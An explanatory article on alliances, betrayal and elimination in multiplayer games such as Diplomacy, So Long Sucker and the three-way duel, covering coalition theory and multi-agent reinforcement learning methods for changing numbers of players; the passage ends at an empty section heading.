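# Negotiation, alliances and betrayal among AI agents in games where players can be eliminated

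## What these games are and what they ask of a player

In some games for three or more players, each player needs the others' help but hopes to finish ahead of them. Players negotiate and form alliances, which are agreements to help or spare each other. No rule enforces these agreements, so a player can betray an ally by breaking one for its own advantage. Players who do badly enough are eliminated while the rest play on. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers became interested in these games because most of the famous victories by game-playing programs, in chess, Go and two-player poker, came in two-sided games where neither side could gain by cooperating. The best-known game of alliances and betrayal is Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer devised in 1954.

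### Diplomacy

Seven players each run one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Of the 75 locations on the map, 34 are supply centres, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds. Russia starts with four centres and the others with three each. The remaining twelve start unowned, and once they are gone, a player can grow only by taking centres from other players. The first to hold 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. The surviving players may also agree to stop and share a draw, which is how most games end according to *Six Hours as a Weekend Dictator* (Carter, 2026), an account of a seven-player game in a London café.

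Each game year has a spring and an autumn turn. *The Rules of Diplomacy* (Wizards of the Coast, 2008) gives players half an hour to negotiate before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. They may talk in private, eavesdrop, spread rumours or sign documents, but nothing they say or sign is binding. Then each player secretly writes an order for each of their units, all the players reveal their orders together, and the moves take effect simultaneously. There are no dice. After the autumn turn, players count their centres and build or disband units to match.

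The combat rule drives players to seek each other's help. All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a province. Suppose France has armies in Marseilles and Gascony, and Germany has one in Burgundy, which borders both. If the army in Marseilles attacks Burgundy alone, the two sides are equal and neither army moves. If the army in Gascony gives up its own move to support the attack, France has two against one, and the German army must retreat.

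Suppose Germany also has an army in Munich, next door to Burgundy, and orders it to support the defence. The attack is now two against two and fails. France needs a third unit, and since players can support each other's moves, an English army in Belgium could make it three against two. England would have to use that army's turn to help and trust France to return the favour. France also takes a risk, because a support order counts only if it names the exact move the other unit makes, so France must tell England beforehand where its army is going. England can use that knowledge to help France, warn Germany, or walk into a province that France is about to leave empty.

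According to Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules*, no player begins with the means to eliminate another alone. A player who has no supply centres at the autumn count must disband every unit, is out of the game and has no share in any later draw. Elimination tends to be gradual, since each lost centre removes a unit and makes the next centre harder to hold. A weak player's best defence is often diplomacy. Carter, playing Turkey under attack from Russia, Austria and Italy, spent the first four game years (about three hours) holding on to a few home provinces and urging everybody else to attack the attackers.

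### What the players cannot see

Every player in Diplomacy can see all the units and who owns each centre. It is still a game of imperfect information, because players write their orders without seeing what the others are writing or hearing the others' private conversations.

The secret orders alone make the game hard for a computer. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) estimate that a player may command up to 17 units, with an average of 26 valid orders each, and that one player's possible combinations of orders on a single turn often exceed 10^20. A good player also has to choose randomly among several sound plans, because an opponent who can guess the plan can block it.

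Ordinary look-ahead search, the method chess programs use, fails when players can hide their moves. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in their paper on the poker program Pluribus, explain why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player chooses in secret and the second then replies. Suppose the first player is a program that looks one move ahead and assumes a perfect opponent, who plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each. All three of the program's options then average zero, so it may play rock every time, and an opponent who notices can win by always playing paper. The value of a move in this game depends on how often the player would make it, which a chess program doesn't need to consider.

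The private conversations are what game theorists call cheap talk, messages that carry no penalty and bind nobody. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cooperate to Compete* that cheap talk can change outcomes even among perfectly rational players. This can happen where interests overlap. If France and England would both profit from the fall of Burgundy, France has a reason to describe its plan truthfully and England has a reason to believe it, at least for this turn. In chess, by contrast, a player who announced a plan would be either helping the opponent or lying, so the opponent would do best to ignore it.

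Researchers use two forms of Diplomacy. In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely. In no-press Diplomacy, they cannot send messages and can signal only through their moves, for instance by supporting a neighbour's unit.

### Gaining together when the total is fixed

A game is constant-sum if the players' payoffs add up to the same total however they play, and zero-sum if that total is zero. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Securing Equal Share* that the two are essentially the same, since shifting the total by a constant doesn't change the strategy. In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not equal the others' loss, so some or all players can gain together.

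With two players, a constant sum means pure conflict: whatever one gains the other loses. It is tempting to carry this over to larger games, and it is a mistake. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study a game in which three players divide a prize of 1. Each picks one of two options, say left or right, without seeing the others' picks. If all three pick the same side, each gets 1/3. If two match and the third differs, the two get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. The prize never grows. Yet any two players can gain by tossing a coin in secret and both picking the side it gives. The third player, who can only guess, will match them half the time, and then each of the two still gets 1/3. The other half of the time they get 1/2 each, so their average share rises from 1/3 to 5/12. No change in such a game can benefit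 everybody, but a change can benefit every member of an alliance that leaves somebody out. (Whether two players will in fact manage to cooperate is another matter, and Hughes and colleagues call the problem an alliance dilemma.)

Two players can also gain by allying against a third in Diplomacy, which Bakhtin and colleagues class as zero-sum. They score a drawn game by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the squares, so the scores always add up to 1. If three survivors have 16, 10 and 8 centres, their scores are about 0.61, 0.24 and 0.15. If the two smaller powers then combine and each takes two centres from the leader, the three players have 12, 12 and 10 centres, and their scores become about 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26. Both allies gain substantially, and their combined gain equals the leader's loss.

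Whether a board game is constant-sum depends on what the players count as a payoff. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for testing language models at full-press Diplomacy, rates a model by the year to which it survives plus its number of centres, with a bonus for winning early. If all seven powers played for that score, the game would be general-sum even with the same board and rules, because a match in which nobody was eliminated could yield a higher total than one in which three powers fell in the first few years.

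### Equilibrium and self-play

The standard idea of good play in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies (one for each player) in which no player can gain by being the only one to change. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time.

In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy has a further and very useful property. Let *x* and *y* be the two players' strategies, which may include choosing at random, and let *A* be the table of the first player's payoffs, so that *x*ᵀ*Ay* is what the first player gets on average. The minimax theorem is the equation

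max over *x* of (min over *y* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*) = min over *y* of (max over *x* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*) = *V*.

Each player picks the strategy with the best worst case. Both choices lead to the same number, *V*, which is the value of the game. The first player can secure at least *V* on average whatever the opponent does. If the game is balanced, or the players take turns at each side, neither has to lose on average. Even if the game has several equilibria, two players who each work one out independently will still be in equilibrium with each other.

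This is the theory behind self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself and doesn't need to have met its eventual opponent. The agent starts with some strategy, perhaps a random one, plays it against itself, shifts towards whatever did better, and repeats. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and so could in principle solve any finite game of this kind given enough computing power.

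This no longer holds with a third player, as the game of left and right shows. (Ge and colleagues use the same game with the payoffs rescaled to 0 when all agree, +1/2 for the majority and −1 for the odd one out.) "Everyone picks left" is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone drops from 1/3 to nothing. So is "everyone picks right". An agent trained by self-play may settle on either, but its training provides no information about which one strangers will use. If it has learned left and plays with two players who always pick right, it gets nothing in every round, even though its strategy is part of an exact equilibrium. If it tossed a coin instead, it would match that pair half the time, for an average of 1/6. No other strategy has a better worst case, because two opponents can always settle on the side that the agent picks no more than half the time. The most a player can guarantee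 itself is therefore 1/6, half of an equal share.

An agent that watched those two opponents for a few rounds would switch to right and collect its third. Ge and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, a player can count on an equal share only if it models its opponents and they all use the same strategy and change it slowly. Opponents who conspire or adapt quickly can leave it with less.

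The lack of such a guarantee sometimes matters very little to somebody who wants to build a strong player. Pluribus learned six-player poker by self-play without one and beat elite professionals. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) likewise reports that an exact equilibrium strategy defeated a variety of realistic opponents. But poker is highly adversarial, and a player seldom needs anybody's help. The missing guarantee matters far more in games where success depends on fitting in with what the other players expect. Language is the clearest example. Bakhtin and colleagues remark in the 2022 paper that agents that learned to communicate only with copies of themselves would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Conventions about whom to support, and when, may be just as arbitrary. The 2021 paper contains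 the first strong evidence that Diplomacy, even without messages, has several incompatible equilibria.

### Other games of the kind

Diplomacy is long and tactically complex, so a player's success or failure may have little to do with alliances. Partly for this reason, O'Neill and colleagues designed Cooperate to Compete, a simpler conquest game similar to Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret objective of holding two particular regions of the map. Players see only the territories they own or border. They can send troops to reinforce an opponent's territory, which makes promises of help more concrete. Whoever eliminates an opponent receives two extra troops.

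Agent Island, which Murphy (2026) modelled on the television contest *Survivor*, has no map. Seven language models talk in private, make speeches and vote out one player per round until two remain. The five eliminated players then choose the winner. So Long Sucker, which John Nash and three colleagues invented in 1950, is a bargaining game for four players with coloured chips. Players trade building materials in Catan and property in Monopoly, both family games.

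| Game | What is hidden | What players can trade | Do agreements bind? | How players leave or enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Orders until all are revealed; private talks | Support, transport by sea, information | No | Out after losing the last supply centre; nobody joins |
| Cooperate to Compete | Distant territories, rivals' objectives, private talks | Troops, information, promises not to attack | No | Out when conquered; nobody joins |
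| So Long Sucker | Intentions only; the chips are in view | Chips and promises of help | No | Out when unable to play a chip; nobody joins |
| Agent Island | Private talks and individual votes | Promised votes, information | No | One voted out per round, keeping a vote on the winner; nobody joins |
| Catan | Cards in hand | Building materials | Swaps are immediate; promises about later turns do not bind | Nobody leaves or joins |
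| Monopoly | Order of the card decks | Property and cash | Swaps are immediate; promises about later turns do not bind | Out when bankrupt; nobody joins |

Trading wool for brick in Catan needs no trust because both players hand over their cards at once, but the rules don't enforce a promise not to block a neighbour's road next turn, just as they don't enforce promises in Diplomacy. The consequences of elimination also differ between games. A player eliminated from Diplomacy can do no further harm to its betrayer, whereas a finalist in Agent Island has to ask for votes from players it helped eliminate.

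## Why alliances form and break when players can be eliminated

In most of these games an eliminated player can't take revenge, so a player invited to join an attack should ask what the attackers will do to each other once the victim is gone. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a theory of coalitions on this question in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). They were thinking of juntas and similar regimes, where no court can hold the rulers to a promise and the loser of a power struggle may be killed. But their model is an abstract game, and small cases can be solved using only addition.

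### Self-enforcing coalitions

Each player has a power, a positive number known to everybody, and a coalition's power γ is the sum of its members' powers. A coalition *Y* drawn from the active players *X* is winning if

γ(*Y*) > α γ(*X*),

where α is a fixed share, at least one half and less than one. With α = 1/2, a coalition needs more than half of the total power.

A winning coalition can eliminate everyone outside it. The survivors keep their powers and the same rule applies again, so any group of them that holds more than the share α of their combined power can eliminate the rest. When the eliminations stop, the remaining players form the ultimate ruling coalition and divide a prize in proportion to their powers. Each player wants above all to be in that coalition. Its second preference is for the coalition's total power to be as small as possible, because the player's own share is then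 larger.

Players may promise to spare each other, but nothing binds them. A coalition is self-enforcing if no part of it is both able and willing to break away. "Able" means winning within the coalition. "Willing" means that the group breaking away would itself last, since nobody gains by joining a purge and falling victim to the next one. The definition looks circular, but it isn't, because one can work upwards from the smallest coalitions:

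1. A single player is self-enforcing.
2. For a larger set *X*, list every smaller coalition within it that is both winning in *X* and self-enforcing.
3. If the list is empty, *X* is self-enforcing and everybody stays.
4. Otherwise the ultimate ruling coalition is the one on the list with the least total power.

Let Φ(*X*) be the ultimate ruling coalition that emerges from *X*, and let *M*(*X*) be the list in step 2, which contains every *Z* smaller than *X* with γ(*Z*) > α γ(*X*) and Φ(*Z*) = *Z*. Then Φ(*X*) is the coalition with the least power among *X* itself and the members of *M*(*X*). The least powerful coalition prevails because each member gets a larger share in it than in any other coalition on the list, and together the members have enough power to impose it. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that no two coalitions have exactly the same power, so Φ(*X*) is unique.

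A bargaining game leads to the same answer. A randomly chosen player proposes a winning coalition, and its members vote. If enough of them accept, they eliminate everyone else and the survivors bargain again. When all players foresee how the game will unfold, there is at most one round of eliminations, because anyone who would be eliminated in a second round refuses to take part in the first. The possibility of betrayal therefore affects the outcome even though no player with perfect foresight is betrayed by an ally.

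### Who stays and who goes

In the following examples α is 1/2, and each player goes by its power.

Take players 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so any two of them can eliminate the third. But the stronger member of any pair holds more than half of the pair's power and could then eliminate its partner. Player 4 would be foolish to help player 5 against player 3, because it would be next. Player 3 should refuse both of the others for the same reason. No pair lasts and no single player has more than 6, so all three stay. (If they could sign binding contracts, players 3 and 4 could safely join forces against player 5.)

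Adding player 10 raises the total to 22, so a coalition now needs more than 11. Player 10 needs only one ally, but it would dominate any ally. Even if players 4 and 5 both joined it, they would have only 9 between them against its 10. Players 3, 4 and 5 have 12 together, which is enough to win, and they already know their alliance is stable, so they eliminate player 10. No promise from player 10 would dissuade them, because it would be strong enough to break its word later.

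Player 10 would be better off weaker. If it could cut its own power to 4.5, the least powerful coalition able to win and hold together would be 3, 4 and 4.5, and player 5 would be eliminated instead. *Too Big to Prevail* reports laboratory evidence of a related effect. In its experiment, coalitions could reopen the division of the prize after they had formed, and a player could suffer from being too strong.

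The weakest player can be eliminated instead of the strongest if nobody needs it as a counterweight. Suppose four players have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, for a total of 23. The three weakest have 13, which is again enough to win, but player 7 is stronger than players 2 and 4 together, so they can't risk joining it. Players 4, 7 and 10 make a better group because none of them is stronger than the other two combined. Even player 10 can be restrained by players 4 and 7, who have 11 between them. The three don't need player 2, so they eliminate it. If the strongest player's power had been 12, all four would have stayed, because players 4 and 7 would have needed player 2 to restrain it.

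The last example has players 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. Player 20 faces opponents with a combined power of 22, so it can't win alone. But if any one of the four others disappeared, the remaining three would have at most 19, and player 20 could eliminate them all. So no smaller coalition that includes player 20 is stable. The four others could combine to eliminate player 20, but player 10 would have to refuse, because players 3, 4 and 5 would then turn on it, as they did above. So all five stay. Player 10 is safe only because a stronger player is present, and if player 20 drops out for any reason, player 10 will be eliminated next.

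Making eliminations harder can put weak players at greater risk. In the earlier example with players 3, 4 and 5, raising α to 2/3 means that a coalition needs more than 8 of the 12. Players 4 and 5 have 9 together. Within their pair, player 5 would need more than 6 to remove player 4 and has only 5. Players 4 and 5 can therefore trust each other and eliminate player 3, who was safe under simple majority rule.

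### How many can remain

When powers are nearly equal and α is 1/2, a coalition is self-enforcing only if it has 1, 3, 7, 15, ... members, where each number is twice the previous one plus one. A pair is unstable because the stronger player has slightly more than half the power and can eliminate the other. Three players stay together because any two of them would form an unstable pair. In a group of four, five or six, some three members have more than half the power and can eliminate the rest. In a group of seven, no three members have enough power to do this, and any four, five or six would fall apart after winning, so the seven stay together.

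The result may not hold if powers are exactly equal or very unequal. Two players with equal power would each hold exactly half, so neither could remove the other. If powers are very unequal, other sizes are possible, such as the five in the last example, though never two when α is 1/2.

Diplomacy starts with seven powers of nearly equal size. If their strength is measured by supply centres alone, with small differences of position breaking ties, they form a self-enforcing coalition. The first elimination would destabilise it, because three of the remaining six could then remove the other three. A majority in Diplomacy can't actually remove players at will, but the calculation shows why one player's elimination can make every other alliance less secure.

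### The three-way duel

A majority in this model always succeeds in eliminating its target. In a three-way duel, or "truel", the players take turns shooting and may miss. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* traces the puzzle to a 1946 collection by Kinnaird.

Math Goes Pop's *Martin Gardner and the Three Way Duel* (2009) works through a version of the three-way duel in which White hits one time in three, Gray hits two times in three, and Black never misses. They fire in that order, over and over, until one is left. Each may choose his target, and White may miss on purpose.

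Black, if he gets a turn with both opponents alive, will shoot Gray, the more dangerous of the two. Gray therefore has to fire at Black. If he fired at White and hit, Black would kill him with the next shot. White's choice depends on how he would fare in a duel with either man. If two players with hit chances *x* and *y* take turns, the first to fire wins with probability

*f* = *x* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) *f*, and so *f* = *x* / (*x* + *y* − *xy*).

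The equation holds because the first player can win either by hitting with his first shot or, if both players miss, by winning the same duel from the start. So if White fires first, he has a 3/7 chance of beating Gray and a 1/3 chance of beating Black.

Suppose White deliberately misses. Gray fires at Black and hits with probability 2/3, which leaves White with the first shot against Gray. If Gray misses, Black kills him, and White has the first shot against Black. White's chance of surviving is

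2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 39.7%.

Gray's chance of survival is 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21 (38.1%), and Black's is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 (22.2%). In this game, less skilled players are more likely to survive.

If White fires at Black instead, he misses two times in three and is no worse off than before. If he hits, it is Gray's turn and White is the only target left. He survives Gray's shot with probability 1/3 and then wins with probability 3/7. His total chance is

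2/3 × 25/63 + 1/3 × 1/3 × 3/7 = 59/189, or about 31.2%.

Firing at Gray is worse still, at 50/189 (26.5%), because a hit leaves White facing Black's certain shot.

White has an advantage because Gray and Black, the two stronger men, have reason to fight each other, and he keeps it by attacking neither. Although White and Gray never agree to cooperate, Gray helps White for one turn by attacking Black. White loses this protection once Gray or Black is dead.

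It would be wrong to conclude that the weakest player should always stand aside. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, give the general condition for players with hit chances *a* > *b* > *c* who fire from weakest to strongest. The weakest should miss on purpose if

*a*²(1 − *b*)²(1 − *c*) − *b*²*c* − *ab*(1 − *bc*)

is negative, and should fire at the strongest if it is positive. In the example above it is −16/27. But let the strongest always hit, the middle player hit 30% of the time and the weakest 20%. The expression is now positive. The weakest survives with probability 28.5% if it fires at the strongest and 27.6% if it passes, since the middle player is too poor a shot to be left to deal with the strongest alone.

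The order of turns matters as much as skill does. Ferguson also describes Martin Shubik's 1954 version, in which a lottery among the survivors decides who fires next. The remaining enemy no longer automatically gets the next turn after a successful shot, so the weakest player does best to join in against the strongest. With hit chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the players win with probabilities 0.296, 0.333 and 0.370 respectively, so the weakest still has the best chance of winning.

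These figures apply to particular combinations of skill. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, consider a league where players of every skill level meet in all possible groups of three. The best shots still win most often across the league if turns are chosen at random, but if players shoot in order from weakest to strongest, the most frequent winners are those who hit about 55% of the time. The best shot does worse in contests with more players, because everyone else aims at that player first.

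### So Long Sucker

The coalition model and the duel give players little to talk about, but So Long Sucker, a chip game by Nash, Mel Hausner, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, consists mostly of talk. Researchers have since had language models play it. Cabinet's *The Games Game Theorists Play* quotes the inventors' introduction, which warns that a player may at some point gain by breaking an agreement.

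In the game So Long Sucker, each of the four players starts with seven chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player puts a chip on the table, starting a new pile or adding to the top of an existing one. If the chip lands on another of the same colour, the player who owns that colour captures the pile, whoever made the move. That player must discard at least one of the captured chips and takes the next turn. De Carufel and Jerade (2024) describe these rules and a later version with fewer chips and a limit of eight piles.

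If a move captures nothing, the player who made it chooses who moves next, and must choose a player whose colour is missing from the pile. If all four colours are in the pile, the turn goes to the player whose topmost chip is furthest down. Captured chips of another player's colour are prisoners, and their holder can play them, give them away or destroy them. A player who receives the turn with no chip to play is eliminated unless somebody gives them one. The last surviving player wins, even with no chips.

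The right to name the next player makes a player's help valuable. De Carufel and Jerade give an example in which Yellow has the turn but is running short of chips, and Red could capture a certain pile if it could move next. Red proposes that Yellow start a new pile with a blue prisoner and name Red as the next player. In return, Red will capture the pile and give Yellow the yellow chip inside. Yellow has to act first, and after that Red's only reason to keep its word is that it may want Yellow's help again. The players make all their deals in public, so the other two also see whether Red keeps its promise.

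In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the final coalition shares a prize, so an alliance can last forever. In So Long Sucker, only one player wins, so every alliance has to end, at the latest when its members are the only players left. The important question is who is better placed when that happens. De Carufel and Jerade completely solve the case in which Blue and Red are the last two players and only blue and red chips remain.

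The simplest boards have no pile taller than one chip, except perhaps a single pile with red on top. On these boards Blue, moving first, can force a win if and only if it holds more blue chips than Red holds red chips, not counting prisoners. For example, on an empty table, Blue with three blue chips beats Red with two red chips and four blue prisoners. Red can delay defeat by playing the prisoners, but it eventually runs out of red chips. If the two numbers are equal, Red wins, so moving first is a disadvantage.

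For a board of any kind, let *b* be the number of blue chips in Blue's hand and *r* the number of red chips in Red's. Consider only piles of two or more chips. Let *B* be the number of blue chips in piles with blue on top, *R* the number of red chips in piles with red on top, and *R*\* the largest number of red chips in any one of those red-topped piles. Blue, moving first, can force a win if and only if *b* is at least 1 and either *r* = 0 or

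*b* + *B* > *r* + *R* − *R*\*.

The formula follows from the winning method. Blue captures every blue-topped pile, discards the red chips in it, and then covers Red's tallest pile with a blue chip, so Red can capture only its other piles. Suppose Blue has two blue chips in hand and two more in a blue-topped pile, while Red has two red chips in hand and three and one in two red-topped piles. Red loses the pile of three, and Blue wins by 4 to 3, even though Red began with six of its own chips within reach and Blue with only four.

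The proof covers the final duel, when there is nothing left to negotiate. It shows that a player should try to bring chips of its own colour to the duel, so it has good reason to count them before helping an ally eliminate the last outsider. De Carufel and Jerade leave open the endgames in which chips of eliminated players are still in use, and all positions with three players.

A more general theorem covers larger numbers of players, at least in games that they can analyse by looking ahead at every move. *Stable Winning Coalitions* proves that every multi-player combinatorial game has a stable coalition that can force a win, and that its members have an incentive to cooperate even though they can't share the victory. In one example, two players can make sure that one of them wins, and the third player, who can't win, decides which. Players may therefore benefit from seeking the support of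 someone who has no chance of winning.

### Where the games depart from the theory

The theory of ruling coalitions assumes that all players know each other's power and that a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. Diplomacy players can count each other's supply centres, but two neighbours who can attack the same province are worth more to each other than two powers at opposite ends of the map. In Cooperate to Compete, a four-player conquest game, territories are hidden, so players can't count what their rivals hold. In So Long Sucker, the number of chips a player holds is a poor measure of strength, since prisoners (chips in other players' colours) may be useless at the end.

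The theory also assumes that each player's power stays fixed, but players grow stronger as they conquer others. Two allies in Diplomacy who divided the whole map evenly would have 17 centres each, one short of the majority needed to win. If each could stop the other from taking one more centre, they would be a lasting pair, which the theory rules out for players of unequal power. Elimination in Diplomacy is also gradual rather than instant, so a player whose ally turns on it often has time to look for new allies.

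Perfect foresight is the most demanding assumption, because each player must also trust the others to have it. Economists tested this with 132 students at the University of Hawaii, who played for pots of mostly $5. The players had powers of 20, 35 and 45, so all three should have stayed in the game, as with powers of 3, 4 and 5. All three stayed in about 30% of the early games played for money and about 40% of the later ones. When player 20 proposed a pair with player 35 and got it, player 35 then eliminated its partner 79% of the time.

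Player 35 did better by seeking out player 20. It earned $2.84 on average when it proposed that pair, compared with the $1.75 it would have had if all three had stayed, because about half of the weakest players accepted such offers. A treacherous alliance can be the most profitable choice against opponents who don't look ahead. The same may be true among AI agents, since none of them can look ahead to the end of a game as large as Diplomacy.

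Finally, the eliminated have no further influence in the theory. This assumption fails in Agent Island, where they vote on the winner.

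## Learning when the number of players changes

A game of Diplomacy can begin with seven players and end with two. The players in Acemoglu and colleagues' theory foresee every elimination, but a program usually has to learn about them by trial and error guided by rewards, which is called reinforcement learning. Most standard methods assume that the players who start a game also finish it. If one drops out, the program's inputs change size, the eliminated player stops receiving rewards, and the survivors may face a game they have seldom practised.

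Researchers have studied these problems mainly in teams whose members share a reward. Their methods for describing the game and building the networks carry over fairly well to rivals, but their solution for rewards after elimination often does not.

### Describing a changing set of players

The usual model for several players with hidden information is the partially observable stochastic game. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black and colleagues, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a starting state and a number of players *N*, which is fixed, so no player can leave. Each player *i* has a set of possible actions and observations and a reward function *R*ᵢ. At every step, all the players observe something and act simultaneously, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state.

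Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, set out a more flexible model, the open Dec-POMDP (short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process). Here *N* is the population of everybody who might ever take part, and *I* is the set of active players at a given step. Only they observe and act. A single function covers whatever happens next:

φ(*s*′, *o*′, *I*′ | *a*, *s*, *I*)

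This is the probability that the next state is *s*′, the players' observations are *o*′ and the active set becomes *I*′, given the current state *s*, the active set *I* and its members' actions *a*. Players therefore leave and join as an ordinary result of play.

All agents in this model share one reward. Describing rivals requires giving each player its own reward function again and deciding what reward a player receives for events that happen while it is inactive.

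In Diplomacy, for example, the state includes the units and the ownership of the supply centres, and the actions are messages and orders. Each player observes the board and its own conversations. A player with no centres at the autumn count leaves *I*, and because nobody joins, *I*′ is either the same as *I* or smaller. There are still 127 possible groups of survivors (2⁷ − 1), including all seven players, and an agent may meet many of them only rarely in training.

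### Taking turns in software

Many programs collect an action from every player at once and return a list of observations and rewards. Terry and colleagues point out that this makes eliminations awkward, because the learning code has to handle lists that change length. In PettingZoo, their library of multi-agent games, agents act one at a time. The selected agent receives an observation and the reward accumulated since its last turn, and after it acts, the program selects the next agent. The environment can also take a turn, to apply the rules or roll dice.

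Games with simultaneous moves fit this scheme too. A turn with *N* players becomes *N* + 1 steps. The players submit their actions one at a time, the program holds them back, and in the last step the environment carries them all out together. Terry and colleagues prove that the two models are equivalent. They compare this to a card game in which players put their cards face down one by one and then turn them all over. Written orders in Diplomacy work the same way.

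When a program treats moves as simultaneous but processes them in order, the order can wrongly change the result. One popular version of a game about cleaning a river had a bug of this kind that went unnoticed for years. Two agents who fired their cleaning beams together could clean either one tile or two, depending on which agent the program had numbered first.

According to PettingZoo's *Basic Usage* guide, when an agent dies, the program marks it as terminated, gives it one last turn in which it must do nothing, and then deletes it from the list of current agents. The last turn lets the agent receive any remaining reward. The program creates an agent by adding a name to the same list. PettingZoo's *AEC API* page describes a second list of all the agents that could ever appear, which can't change during play.

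After the deletion, the dead agent receives no further reward. This does no harm if elimination settles a player's payoff, but if the payoff depends on later events, the agent's reward won't reflect them.

### Credit after elimination

Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) call this the posthumous credit assignment problem in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. It arises in Dungeon Escape, one of their test games, where five agents are trapped with a dragon that holds a key. An agent can kill the dragon only by running into it, which removes both from the game. A teammate can then take the key to the door, and the whole team earns a reward of 1 if any agent escapes.

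Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent stands next to the dragon. If it attacks, the team has an 80% chance of escaping ten steps later. If it holds back, a teammate may still blunder into the dragon, and the chance is 30%. A reward *k* steps away counts for 0.99ᵏ of its full value, which is the discount that Cohen and colleagues use. To the team, the two choices are worth

attack: 0.8 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

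hold back: 0.3 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.27.

But if the agent's record stops at its death, attacking earns it 0 and holding back earns it 0.27 (assuming it survives), so it learns to hold back. Once all five agents have learned this, none of them attacks the dragon, and the 30% chance disappears too.

Something like this happened in the experiment. Agents were trained with PPO, a standard method, using only each agent's own experience. They escaped about half the time, when one of them hit the dragon by accident. Their rewards fell as training went on, apparently because they were learning to avoid the dragon.

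Cohen and colleagues solve the problem with a critic, a network used only in training to estimate future reward. Their critic estimates the whole team's reward from the agents that are still active. In the example, one step after the attack, it should estimate the value of the survivors' position as 0.8 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.73. The value of the attack is then 0.99 × 0.73 ≈ 0.72, which is correct even though the attacker is no longer in the game when the escape happens.

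The method also separates one agent's contribution from the others' by subtracting a baseline. The baseline is the team's expected reward if this agent chose its action again with its current probabilities and the others acted as before. If the agent attacks half the time, the baseline is about 0.50, so attacking scores +0.23 and the agent learns to attack more often. If the record were cut off at the agent's death, the baseline would be 0.14 and attacking would score −0.14.

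An older solution is to keep dead agents nominally in the game by placing each in an absorbing state, a dummy state that no action can change, until the game ends. They therefore still receive the team's later reward. In practice, the program usually fills a dead agent's slot with zeros, which is known as padding. The critic then needs a slot for every agent that could be active, and it has to learn which slots to ignore.

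To measure how much this hurts learning, Cohen and colleagues trained small networks to compute the average of up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75. One network received zeros in place of the missing numbers. It learned more slowly as the maximum number of zeros increased, and a network that received only the real numbers did much better. The task became much easier when the number of zeros was fixed, so the main difficulty was that the number varied. Using 0.4 as the filler instead of zero made the task impossible, because the network couldn't distinguish it from a real number.

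They then compared their method, MA-POCA, with PPO and with COMA, an earlier method that uses the same kind of baseline but here had padded inputs. They trained each method ten times on four games. Agents could appear or die in two of the games, and in both MA-POCA learned far faster than COMA. One of these was Baton Pass, in which each agent collects an orb and then presses a button to create its successor. PPO did not find the best strategy in any of the four games.

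COMA did eventually find it, though, so padding solved the credit problem, if slowly. MA-POCA was also slightly faster in the two games where no agents were added or removed, so its advantage didn't come entirely from handling those changes.

All four games give a single team reward, but in Diplomacy an eliminated player has no share in the result, even if its former ally wins. It is therefore correct to end that player's record at elimination with a payoff of zero. If France received credit for England's later victory, it would learn to sacrifice itself for England, which is not good play. Players should receive credit for what happens after their elimination only in games where the rules, or the players' own goals, give them a stake in it.

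### Networks that accept any number of players

MA-POCA avoids padding by using attention, the mechanism central to modern language models. An encoder first turns each active player's observation into a fixed-length list of numbers. For each of these players, the network then computes how relevant every player is, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to combine the players' information. It then averages the results over the players. Eliminated players are left out of these calculations. The output has the same length for three players as for seven, and it doesn't depend on the order in which the program lists them.

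Graph networks treat the players as points joined by lines, and apply the same small network to every point and another to every line. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, use this to estimate what a combination of everybody's actions is worth to the learning agent:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σⱼ *Q*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ | *s*) + Σⱼ≠ₖ *Q*ⱼₖ(*a*ⱼ, *a*ₖ | *s*).

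The first sum has a term for each player's action and the second has a term for each pair of actions. A separate network predicts what the other players will do, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected value. With five players and six actions each, there are 7,776 combinations of actions, but only 30 single actions and 360 pairs to evaluate.

The formula leaves out gains that need three players acting together. In the last section, players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 could eliminate player 10, but only if all three took part. If an attack by one or two players achieves nothing, the formula also gives a value of zero to an attack by all three. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may not suit every reward function. This omission would be a serious handicap in a game about forming majorities.

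### Teammates who come and go

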